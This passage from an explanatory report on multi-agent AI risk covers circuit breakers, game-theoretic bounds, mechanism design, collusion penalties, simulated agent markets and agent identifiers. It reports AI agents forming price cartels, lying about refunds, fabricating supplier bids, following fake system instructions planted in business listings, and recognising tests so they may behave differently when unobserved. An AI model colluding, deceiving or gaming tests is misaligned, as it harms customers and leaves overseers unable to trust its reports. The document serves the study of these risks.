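The owners could agree to halt at the same time, but each would want proof that the other had stopped. An opponent might also set off a breaker on purpose, since a defender that halts automatically is easier to attack. Sarao's fake orders show that people will falsify the signals that automated systems monitor if they can profit from it.

The 2010 crash suggests a different danger. Trading firms weren't fighting each other, but each stopped trading to protect itself, and together they left the market without buyers. If many companies' agents run a delivery network and each has its own breaker, a small disturbance could shut down most of them at once.

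### Actions that cannot be undone

The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May 2010 after the market closed. If an agent publishes private records, that can't be undone, because other people may have copied them. A circuit breaker also doesn't stop anything agents do before they reach its limit. If it halts them after they have deleted 10,000 files, those files are lost unless the system keeps deleted files for a while.

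For irreversible actions, a compulsory delay is safer than a halt afterwards. A system can hold a large payment for an hour or keep deleted files for a week so that people have time to notice a mistake. The delay does little harm when speed doesn't matter. But an agent that has to block an intruder within seconds can't wait an hour, so its owner has to accept some irreversible mistakes or some successful attacks.

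### Autonomous weapons

War combines all of these difficulties. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which opposing states' autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate a crisis before people can intervene. Opposing forces keep their programs secret and try to deceive each other, so neither can test in advance how the two sets of weapons will interact. War also lacks an authority that can halt the fighting for both sides, as a stock exchange can suspend trading.

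The obvious remedy is to require a person's approval before a weapon attacks. American military policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI calls for human oversight and procedures to manage escalation when states' cyber agents confront each other.

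Competition discourages such rules. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have an advantage over systems that keep people in the loop. A side that waits for a person's approval may lose its weapons before it can use them if the other side doesn't wait. Both sides could be better off with slower weapons, but each would have to trust the other to keep its weapons slow, and software is easy to change and hard to inspect from outside.

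The case for human control is strongest for nuclear weapons. Decisions to use them are extremely rare, so nobody will approve them out of fatigue, and a state whose weapons can survive a first strike doesn't have to answer within seconds. Simulated crises in which language models never conceded suggest that a person could also refuse to escalate where an AI system might not. But leaders would still depend on information from their systems, and if faster weapons had already been fighting for an hour, a president might fully control the final decision without having controlled any of the events that led to it.

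## Rules that limit outcomes without predicting them

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, whether the cause is frost, an open window or a crowd of guests. Engineers call this feedback control, in which a device measures the quantity it is meant to hold steady and acts to reduce any deviation from the target. Unlike a circuit breaker, which halts an activity, feedback control lets it continue.

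Like a fuse, the thermostat works without a detailed forecast. Its designer only had to know that heating warms a room. But mistakes about such effects can be harmful. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash also relied on feedback, but its own sales helped raise the trading volume it was responding to.

In the 1950s, the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on this kind of control that he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The controller then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. If a network operator has three responses to 12 kinds of attack, there will be at least four possible outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, the operator can achieve it for at most three of the attacks.

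A thermostat needs only two responses, turning the heating on or off, because many kinds of bad weather have the same effect on the room. It fails in a heatwave, when the room needs cooling. Capable agents are harder to control because they can invent new kinds of attack, which the overseer may not have a response to. An overseer can either add responses or restrict what the agents can do. A marketplace that accepts only a price and a quantity from each agent has far fewer disturbances to deal with than one where agents can run code.

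### How much selfish choices can cost

Rules can also limit the damage agents do while leaving them free to choose. In a standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, many drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everybody uses it, x becomes 1, and the average trip takes an hour.

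If only a share x took the second road, the average cost would be x·x + (1 − x)·1. This reaches its minimum of 0.75 when x is one half. Selfish choices therefore cost 1/0.75, or 4/3, times as much as the best arrangement. Economists and computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

A toll of 0.5 on the second road would produce the best arrangement. Drivers would switch to the first road until the second cost x + 0.5 = 1, which happens when half of them use each. The road authority has to know how traffic affects travel times but doesn't have to know anything about individual drivers. (Each driver still pays 1 in time and tolls together, so drivers only gain if the authority gives the money back.)

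The ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible for a road network of any size, if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and travel times rise linearly with traffic. The ratio can be higher if travel times rise faster than linearly. For example, if the travel time on the second road is x¹⁰, which stays close to zero until the road is almost full, the ratio rises to about 3.5. Computer systems that slow down abruptly near capacity may be more like this.

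When each agent is large enough to affect the others, and the delay at a server rises in a straight line with the number of agents using it, the bound is 5/2. In the following example, four agents use servers W, X, Y and Z. The delay at a server equals the number of agents using it, and an agent that needs two servers waits at both.

| Agent | First option | Second option | Delay if all take the first | Delay if all take the second |
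|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X and Y | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | X | W and Z | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Z | X | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Y | W | 1 | 2 |

The total delay is 4 if all the agents take their first options and 10 if all take their second. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the slower one, agent 1 would still wait 3 if it alone switched to W, because two others are already there, and none of the others would gain by switching either. An observer may not be able to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, but can be sure that the total delay at any equilibrium is at most 10.

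### Why the bound survives chaos

The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden found a general way to prove such bounds. Let s be the choices the agents make now and s* any other set of choices, such as the best arrangement. Cᵢ is agent i's cost, and C is the total. Write (s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the case where agent i alone switches to its part in s*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ above 0 and μ below 1, if for every s and s*

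Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

where the sum runs over all the agents. The left side adds up what each agent would pay if it switched alone. The condition means that these switches can't be too expensive compared with the total costs of the two arrangements.

At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is no larger than the left side. It follows that C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and rearranging gives

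C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] C(s*)

*Learning in Games* (2016) gives the values of λ and μ for the two kinds of traffic. With many tiny drivers, λ is 1 and μ is 1/4, so the ratio is at most 4/3. With larger agents, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so the ratio is at most 5/2.

The second pair of values comes from looking at one server at a time. If z agents use a server now and y would use it in the best arrangement, each of those y agents would face a delay of at most z + 1 if it alone switched there. Their combined delay is then at most y(z + 1), which never exceeds (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² when y and z are whole numbers. Adding up this inequality over all the servers gives the smoothness condition. In the four-agent example, both sides equal 10, so the bound is exact. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out, however, that smoothness gives only an upper limit on the price of anarchy, and the true figure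 may be lower.

The argument also works for agents that never settle down. An agent's regret is the difference between its average cost so far and what the best single action would have cost it on average against the same moves by the others. Suppose that each of n agents has a regret of at most ε. On average, then, each agent does at least as well, to within ε, as if it had always played its part in s*. Adding up the agents and applying the smoothness condition in every round gives

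average total cost ≤ [λC(s*) + nε]/(1 − μ)

This proof doesn't assume that the agents' choices settle or repeat, so the bound also covers chaotic learning. As the agents' regret falls towards zero, the bound approaches the one for an equilibrium. People can therefore know roughly how well a group will do on average, even if they can't forecast any particular round.

However, a bound on the average still allows a disastrous round, so it is good enough for traffic delays but not for power cuts. If the best possible total is 4 and the bound is 5/2 times that, the average must eventually be no more than 10. A game with a total of 5 in each of 99 rounds and 500 in one has an average of 9.95, which is within the bound.

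The standard guarantee also assumes the situation stays the same. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) notes that the usual result for auctions holds for a fixed set of players whose individual valuations don't change. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (2015) studies players who come and go, and considers learners whose regret must stay low over any stretch of time, not only since the start.

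### A new road that slows everyone down

Guarantees of this kind don't show whether a particular change will help. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

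The authority now opens a free and instant link from A to B. A driver can use both narrow roads, which take at most 40 minutes each, so they are always faster than the wide ones. All 4,000 drivers do this, so the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess.

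The 4/3 bound still holds. With the link open, the best arrangement would average about 64.7 minutes, and the actual 80 minutes is only 1.24 times that. But the link added 15 minutes to everyone's journey, and an authority that knew only the bound would not have foreseen this. It would also have had to work out how drivers respond to the link. A company that gives its agents a faster connection to a shared service could make the same mistake.

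Setting rules therefore still requires some prediction. The authority needs to know what the drivers want and how their choices affect one another, but not which road each driver will take.

### Choosing the rules

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rules of an interaction so that self-interested agents produce an acceptable result. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

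Suppose an agent bids for an hour of computing time worth 70 to its principal, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the highest rival bid is 60, the agent wins by bidding 70 and pays 60, a gain of 10. A higher bid would not change this, and a bid below 60 would lose the gain. If the highest rival bid is 80, the agent loses by bidding 70 and pays nothing. Bidding 90 would win, but the agent would pay 80 for something worth 70. Bidding the true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

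The auctioneer can therefore give the hour to whoever values it most without predicting any bids. Even a superhuman agent can't do better than bid honestly. This is probably the most encouraging result in mechanism design for people who expect to be outclassed, but it depends on several assumptions that capable agents could undermine.

Collusion is the most obvious danger. If three agents value the hour at 70, 60 and 20, the first should pay 60. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays 20, and the two can share the 40 saved. Agents in experiments have colluded on prices without anyone telling them to. The smoothness bound doesn't cover such agents because they have high regret, which is measured against the moves the others actually made. A seller that keeps its price high while its rivals do the same could have earned more by undercutting them.

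The auctioneer must also know which bidders are separate. A seller who expects a high bid could enter a false bidder at 65 and raise the price from 60 to 65. AI agents are easy to copy, so false bidders could be much more common among them than among people unless somebody verifies who is behind each agent.

Mechanisms also depend on correct assumptions about the effects of agents' actions and about their objectives. The toll in Pigou's example works only if the authority knows how traffic slows the road, and agents that report delays may have reason to exaggerate them. Bidders are assumed to care only about their own gains, but an agent that became competitive through training could bid 79 when it expects a rival to bid 80, just to make the rival pay more.

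Finally, the rules limit outcomes only if they stay fixed. An auction's rules don't constrain a bidder that can break into the auctioneer's computer. The Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents hoped to fool a scorer, makes this a realistic worry. Anthropic describes designing social systems for actors that can copy and improve themselves as an open problem.

### Mediators and contracts

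Several groups have tested whether rules like these improve cooperation among language-model agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of changing a game so that selfish players have reason to cooperate: repeated play with the same partner, information about a new partner's past behavior, mediators, and contracts.

A mediator is a trusted program that plays for any agent that asks it to, following a plan everyone can read. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where two agents get 3 each by holding back and 1 each by flooding a service, the plan could be to hold back if both agents delegate and to flood if only one does. If both delegate, they get 3 each. If one delegates and the other floods, the mediator floods too, and they get 1 each. Delegating is never worse than flooding, whatever the other agent does.

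A contract changes the payoffs by adding payments between the players. Suppose both agents agree that whoever floods pays the other 3. If the other agent holds back, flooding is now worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from holding back. If the other agent floods, holding back is worth 0 + 3 = 3, while flooding is worth 1 because the two payments cancel. Both agents should therefore hold back.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games and told each model to maximise its own points. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

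| Rule added to the game | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the histories of a partner's past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, if repeated play is likely enough to continue. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every rule, so the rules don't guarantee cooperation. The large differences in cooperation between these rules therefore depend on how the models behave, which the theory doesn't predict. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

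Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Cooperation rose to at least 99% of the possible gain under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to about 2% without any added rule. This suggests that competition between models could strengthen good rules, although the simulation included only these six models and didn't let any of them learn to exploit the rules.

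The agents didn't gain equally from contracts. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. The agents also wrote their own rules, which can be a problem for their principals. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, one agent under a similar arrangement proposed a contest it expected to win.

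The wording of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a small board of coloured squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and on many boards an agent needs its partner's chips to reach the goal. Agents could promise to supply the chips for each other's later steps. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises on average.

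The agents' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum when a program enforced their contracts. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a program-enforced one. Both reached it in 46% of games when the contract was the text of their negotiation, which an AI judge interpreted at each step.

Contracts in code and contracts in ordinary language covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer extra deals to cover the rest, often saying that the contract had already dealt with the matter. Wyse and colleagues played each model only against itself and, for all but one model, only once per board and type of contract. They also accept that code may do worse than ordinary language when something unforeseen happens. Code worked well here partly because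 few unexpected things can happen on a small board.

### Enforcing a ban

Contracts help agents cooperate, so they could also help a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested rules meant to prevent it. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times each without rules, with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and with penalties.

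In the third version, an ordinary program checked public market data for signs of collusion. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profits, and could also suspend it from the market. Firms could reduce their penalties by competing again. Strong or severe collusion occurred in 71% of runs without rules, 69% with the written ban and 24% with penalties. Severe collusion alone fell from 50% without rules to under 6% with penalties.

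The comparison is good evidence that penalties work better than instructions, which fits the earlier finding that warnings often failed to stop agents from colluding. But the main measure of success was how far the firms had divided up the products, and the program punished firms based on much the same thing. This measure would not have detected collusion between two firms that split both products equally and jointly cut output to raise prices. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in this market before the final runs, and they were testing their own system.

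### Designed markets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose applying such rules to whole economies of agents. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Making its boundary with the human economy less permeable, for instance with a separate currency for agents, could slow the spread of a crash. The researchers expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge if no one deliberately designs it.

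In one proposal, Tomašev and colleagues would give every user an equal budget of a currency that the user's agent could spend in auctions for computing power, data and other shared resources. The aim is that no user would prefer what another ended up with. They admit that equal budgets may not be enough, because more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of what they buy. A second-price auction for one item would remove the bidding advantage, but more capable agents could still get more out of what they win. The proposal also leaves out people who have no agent.

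In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat market design as the first of four layers of defence, followed by safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. They worry that general intelligence could first appear in a network of narrower agents that pool their skills, leaving developers no single system to test. They suggest that such a network might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because people could regulate the transactions between agents instead of trying to understand the inner workings of an opaque system.

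Some of their rules derive directly from Pigou's. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else, so it would pay a higher fee the more its data repeats what is already there. Agents taking on risky work would deposit a bond, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found they had acted maliciously or negligently.

The size of the bond needed to deter misconduct depends on how often the overseer detects it. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating and keeps the money even if it is caught. If the overseer catches half of all cheating, a bond above 200 is enough to deter the agent. If the overseer catches only a tenth, the bond must exceed 1,000, which many honest owners could not afford. If agents become better at hiding what they do, the market will need larger bonds or there will be more cheating.

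Tomašev and colleagues would also keep details of the monitoring secret so that agents can't game it. Secrecy makes sense for inspections, but the mechanisms that have worked in experiments let agents read the mediator's plan or the contract's terms before deciding what to do. A designer can publish the penalties and hide how the market detects violations, as tax authorities do, although capable agents may learn the detection methods by trial and error.

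The hardest problem is securing the boundary between the agents' market and the outside world. Agents that could affect nothing outside their market would be safe but useless, and every channel to the outside is a possible way around the rules. Tomašev and colleagues propose having people check important actions before they take effect, but acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate them. The experiments with mediators, contracts and fines don't test this boundary, because their agents couldn't act outside the game.

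## Testing groups of agents before they are released

Developers can test the rules of a market, and the agents that will use it, in a simulation before anyone's money depends on them. For example, in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft, AI assistants buy for customers and AI agents sell for businesses. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

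The agents share an environment in which they can search for businesses, exchange messages, make offers and pay. An assistant might know that its customer wants a plate of flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music, but it has to ask the restaurants what they offer and at what price. The researchers told each assistant to meet all its customer's requirements as cheaply as possible. A customer's gain from a purchase is

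value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $10 on average, a customer who pays $8 at a suitable restaurant gains 20 − 8 = $12. One who pays $6 at a restaurant without live music loses $6.

Bansal and colleagues judged each group by comparing the customers' total gains with the best total that any set of purchases could have achieved. When each assistant received the three best matches from the market, groups using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market also reduced total gains, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may handle long lists better.

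Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. This might matter little to one customer, but across a whole market it means that a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its food or cutting its prices. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could come to compete on speed, though they didn't observe this because the businesses in their market couldn't learn from experience.

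### How many runs are enough

If prices collapse in a market of 100 agents, the tester has seen one collapse, not 100, so the sample size is the number of runs. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which may be enough to estimate an average over 100 customers but is far too few to rule out an occasional disaster. A group that fails in 45% of runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through five runs without failing (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 runs without a failure, and to rule out a rate of 1%, the tester needs 299.

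Repeating a long test is expensive. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and TechFeed reports that one run uses 60 to 100 million tokens. Fifty-nine runs would use about 3.5 to 5.9 billion tokens. Testers can learn more from each run by also counting milder warning signs, such as an agent proposing a cartel that the others reject.

### Choosing which groups to test

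Suppose 20 models are in use and agents work in groups of five, which may include several copies of the same model. The number of possible groups is

(24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 42,504

Testing each possible group of agents 59 times would take 2.5 million runs. If each agent can also have one of three roles, there are 60 kinds of agent and about 7.6 million possible groups, even with the same tools and instructions.

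Testers can only try a sample of the possible groups. If 1% of the groups reliably go wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a random sample gives every possible group the same chance of being tested, and some groups will be much more common in real use, so it makes sense to test those first. For example, if one model runs 60% of all agents and agents meet at random, about 8% of real groups will consist of five copies of that model, although that is only one of the 42,504 possible groups.

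Testers can also choose a diverse set of groups. With 20 models, 21 well-chosen groups of five are enough to bring every pair of different models together at least once, and 20 more groups can test each model with copies of itself. These tests have a good chance of exposing problems that arise whenever two particular models meet, but they could easily miss problems that require three particular models, or two models in particular roles.

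Testers can also include partners that try to cause harm. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses invent awards, accuse competitors of food poisoning, or hide fake system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and the fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. Testers who used only honest businesses would have missed this difference.

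A diagram of the system can also suggest where to look for risks. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes Agentology, a graphical language that researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany developed. Some of its diagrams show how information flows among agents, people and their surroundings, and others show how the process develops over time. Users look for known patterns of risk, such as agents that learn from one another's output until its quality declines, or close links that let a local error spread. The researchers applied the method to an electricity grid with agents at every level from households to cross-border trade, and to a welfare system in which agents' assessments build up into lasting scores.

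Such a diagram of the 2010 flash crash would have shown the feedback between the fund's program and trading volume, but not that this feedback became dangerous at about 11 trades per contract. Someone has to measure or simulate the system to find that threshold.

### Vending-Bench Arena and a change in training

Vending-Bench also has a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs, the company that created the test, scores each agent by its final bank balance. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company.

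Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the company's tests of the model before its release, Anthropic did not give Opus 4.8 the training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents that had contributed to such behaviour in Opus 4.7.

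Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models, so Anderson goes too far when he writes that the cartels disappeared too. In one run it agreed on prices with two competitors and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they broke such agreements.

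The new model was also worse at business. The table shows the final balances in the single-agent test, where each model started with $500. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons.

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Andon Labs found it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. The change in training may not fully explain the drop in performance. Andon Labs suspects that at the Max setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more often and lost useful information.

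The two models probably also differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. It is still good evidence that developers can change how their agents treat others once they have seen the behaviour in a test. But developers may be reluctant to do so, because the training that had encouraged dishonesty also seems to have made the agent better at its job. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging dishonesty.

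The improvement didn't last. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Anthropic's next model "a step back toward the earlier models". Claude Opus 5 followed in July and set a record in the single-agent test with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids during the test. TechFeed relays a report that it also colluded with rival agents in the Arena, where it finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and developers need to repeat the test for each release.

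### What developers publish

Few developers report tests of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes team versions of two search tests, and its card for Opus 4.8 has a section on teams that search the web or write software. Anderson did not count these in August 2026, when writing that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any developer's system card, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5.

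Those tests measure how well a team does its job, not whether its members collude, fight or mislead one another, so Anderson's broader complaint still applies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, lists the same two kinds of team test. It has no section on Vending-Bench, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn how the model treats its competitors.

### The AI Village

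A simulation usually lasts hours or days and has one goal, but the research initiative AI Digest has run its AI Village for more than a year. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. The agents have their own computers, a group chat and email, and they get a new goal every one to three weeks, such as opening a merchandise store or reducing global poverty. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

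She observed a problem that a short test would probably miss. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. The summaries tend to leave out doubts, so "probably fixed" can become "fixed", and the agent later relies on that claim. Other agents may then copy the claim into their own documents and base decisions on it.

The agents write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they rarely go back to them, even though they can search the Village's history, so they learn the same lessons again. Giving a group a shared archive may therefore do little good on its own.

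The Village can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but their causes are hard to find there because the number of agents and their goals have both changed, and there is no control group for comparison. Researchers could try to reproduce these problems in a simulation, where they can change one thing at a time.

### Whether the results carry over

Some failures appear only in large groups. Suppose an agent with a false belief has a 10% chance of passing it on to each agent it talks to before someone corrects it. In a small test where each agent talks to five others, every misled agent misleads 0.5 more on average, so the error reaches about two agents in total, including the first, and dies out. In a large deployment where each agent talks to 20 others, every misled agent misleads two more on average, and the error can spread through most of the group. The threshold is ten contacts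 per agent, so tests with five or fewer will show only small, harmless outbreaks.

But the tester can measure the 10% in the small group and calculate the threshold from it. This works if agents are as easy to mislead in a large group as in a small one, which is doubtful if they trust a claim more after hearing it from several others. Testing groups of a few different sizes would help check this. Even then, the tester has to know which quantity to measure, and agents that interact chaotically may remain unpredictable in groups of any size.

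Agents may also realise they are in a test. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. It once turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks such refusals generally came from fear of the consequences rather than ethics. Such an agent might behave worse where it expects nobody to be watching. A test can also make an agent look worse than it would be in real use, because an agent that believes no real person will be hurt may feel free to cheat.

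Making tests more realistic makes them somewhat harder for models to recognise. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that continued real work in a working software environment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real tasks from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour changed only modestly, which is reassuring. But these checks mostly concerned a single agent, and in a group, one agent that recognises the test can tell the others.

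Simulated customers are also easier to cheat than real ones. A real customer who doesn't get a refund may complain publicly, sue or stop buying, so dishonesty might be less profitable than it is in Vending-Bench. But real people also look for weaknesses, as the researchers did when they tricked agents on a shared chat server. Businesses that discovered how much assistants favour the first offer would surely start answering faster. Bansal and colleagues suggest extending their market so that agents learn over time and people take part alongside them.

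A developer can also release agents gradually, for instance by letting a few hundred trade small sums with real customers before allowing thousands to trade freely. This would show how people react, but some of those people might lose money. The small trial would not reveal failures that occur only with thousands of agents, so the developer would have to keep watching as it adds agents and be able to remove them.

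## Identifying agents and assigning responsibility across organisations

A company can inspect and switch off its own agents, but not those of a supplier or a competitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts groups of agents into three tiers by how much governance they have in common:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Basis for trust |
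|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which governs every agent | An insurer's claims-processing agents | The organisation knows where each agent came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a marketplace | A buyer's agent negotiating with a supplier's | The shared framework vouches for members |
| Open environment | Nobody | An agent dealing with strangers on the open web | Each side checks the other, or there is no trust |

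With each row down the table, a company can see and control less. In a marketplace, each organisation's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems, so a company can watch its agents closely and still not notice that they are part of a wider price-fixing pattern. It also can't take back a deal or a file once another organisation has it. It has to ask the other side to cooperate or go through a dispute process, which is far slower than the agents.

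A company can drop a tier by accident when its customer-service agent, designed to talk to people, starts dealing with customers' own agents, which the company doesn't govern. Some companies may also prefer not to monitor their agents, because collusion between sellers' agents benefits the sellers at their customers' expense. The Australian report therefore recommends that the marketplace's rules make monitoring compulsory.

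### What an agent identifier records

An agent identifier is a record that ties an agent's actions to the system and the principal behind them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which links a plane to its maintenance and incident history. The paper proposes a separate identifier for each "instance", roughly one user's session with a system, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

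The identifier is a string of characters, with one part for the system and another for the instance. The record would also link to the developer's description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or were created by it. Suppose a fraudster's agent starts several other agents through different AI companies and has each make scam calls. The telephone company stores each caller's identifier with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

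Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add two things that a record could carry. One is a link to a legal identity, such as a person or a company. The other is a set of certificates, for instance that an agent deletes confidential information after use. Combining the two proposals, the process could work like this:

1. The deployer, meaning the company that runs the agent, creates the identifier when the agent starts.
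2. An existing login or a digital identity scheme confirms who the principal is, and the deployer links that identity to the identifier.
3. The deployer signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
4. The agent sends the record along with its requests to services and its messages to other agents.
5. The recipient checks the signature and any certificates, then decides whether to deal with the agent.
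6. The recipient stores the identifier with its own log of what the agent did.

A trusted intermediary could keep the principal's name private and release it only when somebody has a good reason to ask, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators.

Part of this already exists for payments. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks involved can each see that an agent made the purchase.

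### Forged and misleading records

An attacker could alter a record on its way to the recipient, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a genuine record to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures expose forgeries. Preventing the reuse of genuine records is more complicated, because the deployer has to bind each record to the particular outputs of one agent. Standards for tracing the origin of images and other content already do something similar.

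A genuine record can still be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. Certificates can also mislead people if the certifier doesn't check anything. TRUSTe certified the privacy policies of websites, often without making any checks. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from a certificate.

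### Joining the logs after an accident

Suppose a clinic owns a batch of vaccines that spoil after three hours without refrigeration. The supplier has hired a haulier to carry them and a warehouse to store them, and both firms use AI agents. The haulier allows its agent to leave medicines unrefrigerated for up to two hours to save fuel, and the warehouse gives its agent the same limit to save electricity. Each agent uses its full two hours, so the vaccines go unrefrigerated for four hours and spoil.

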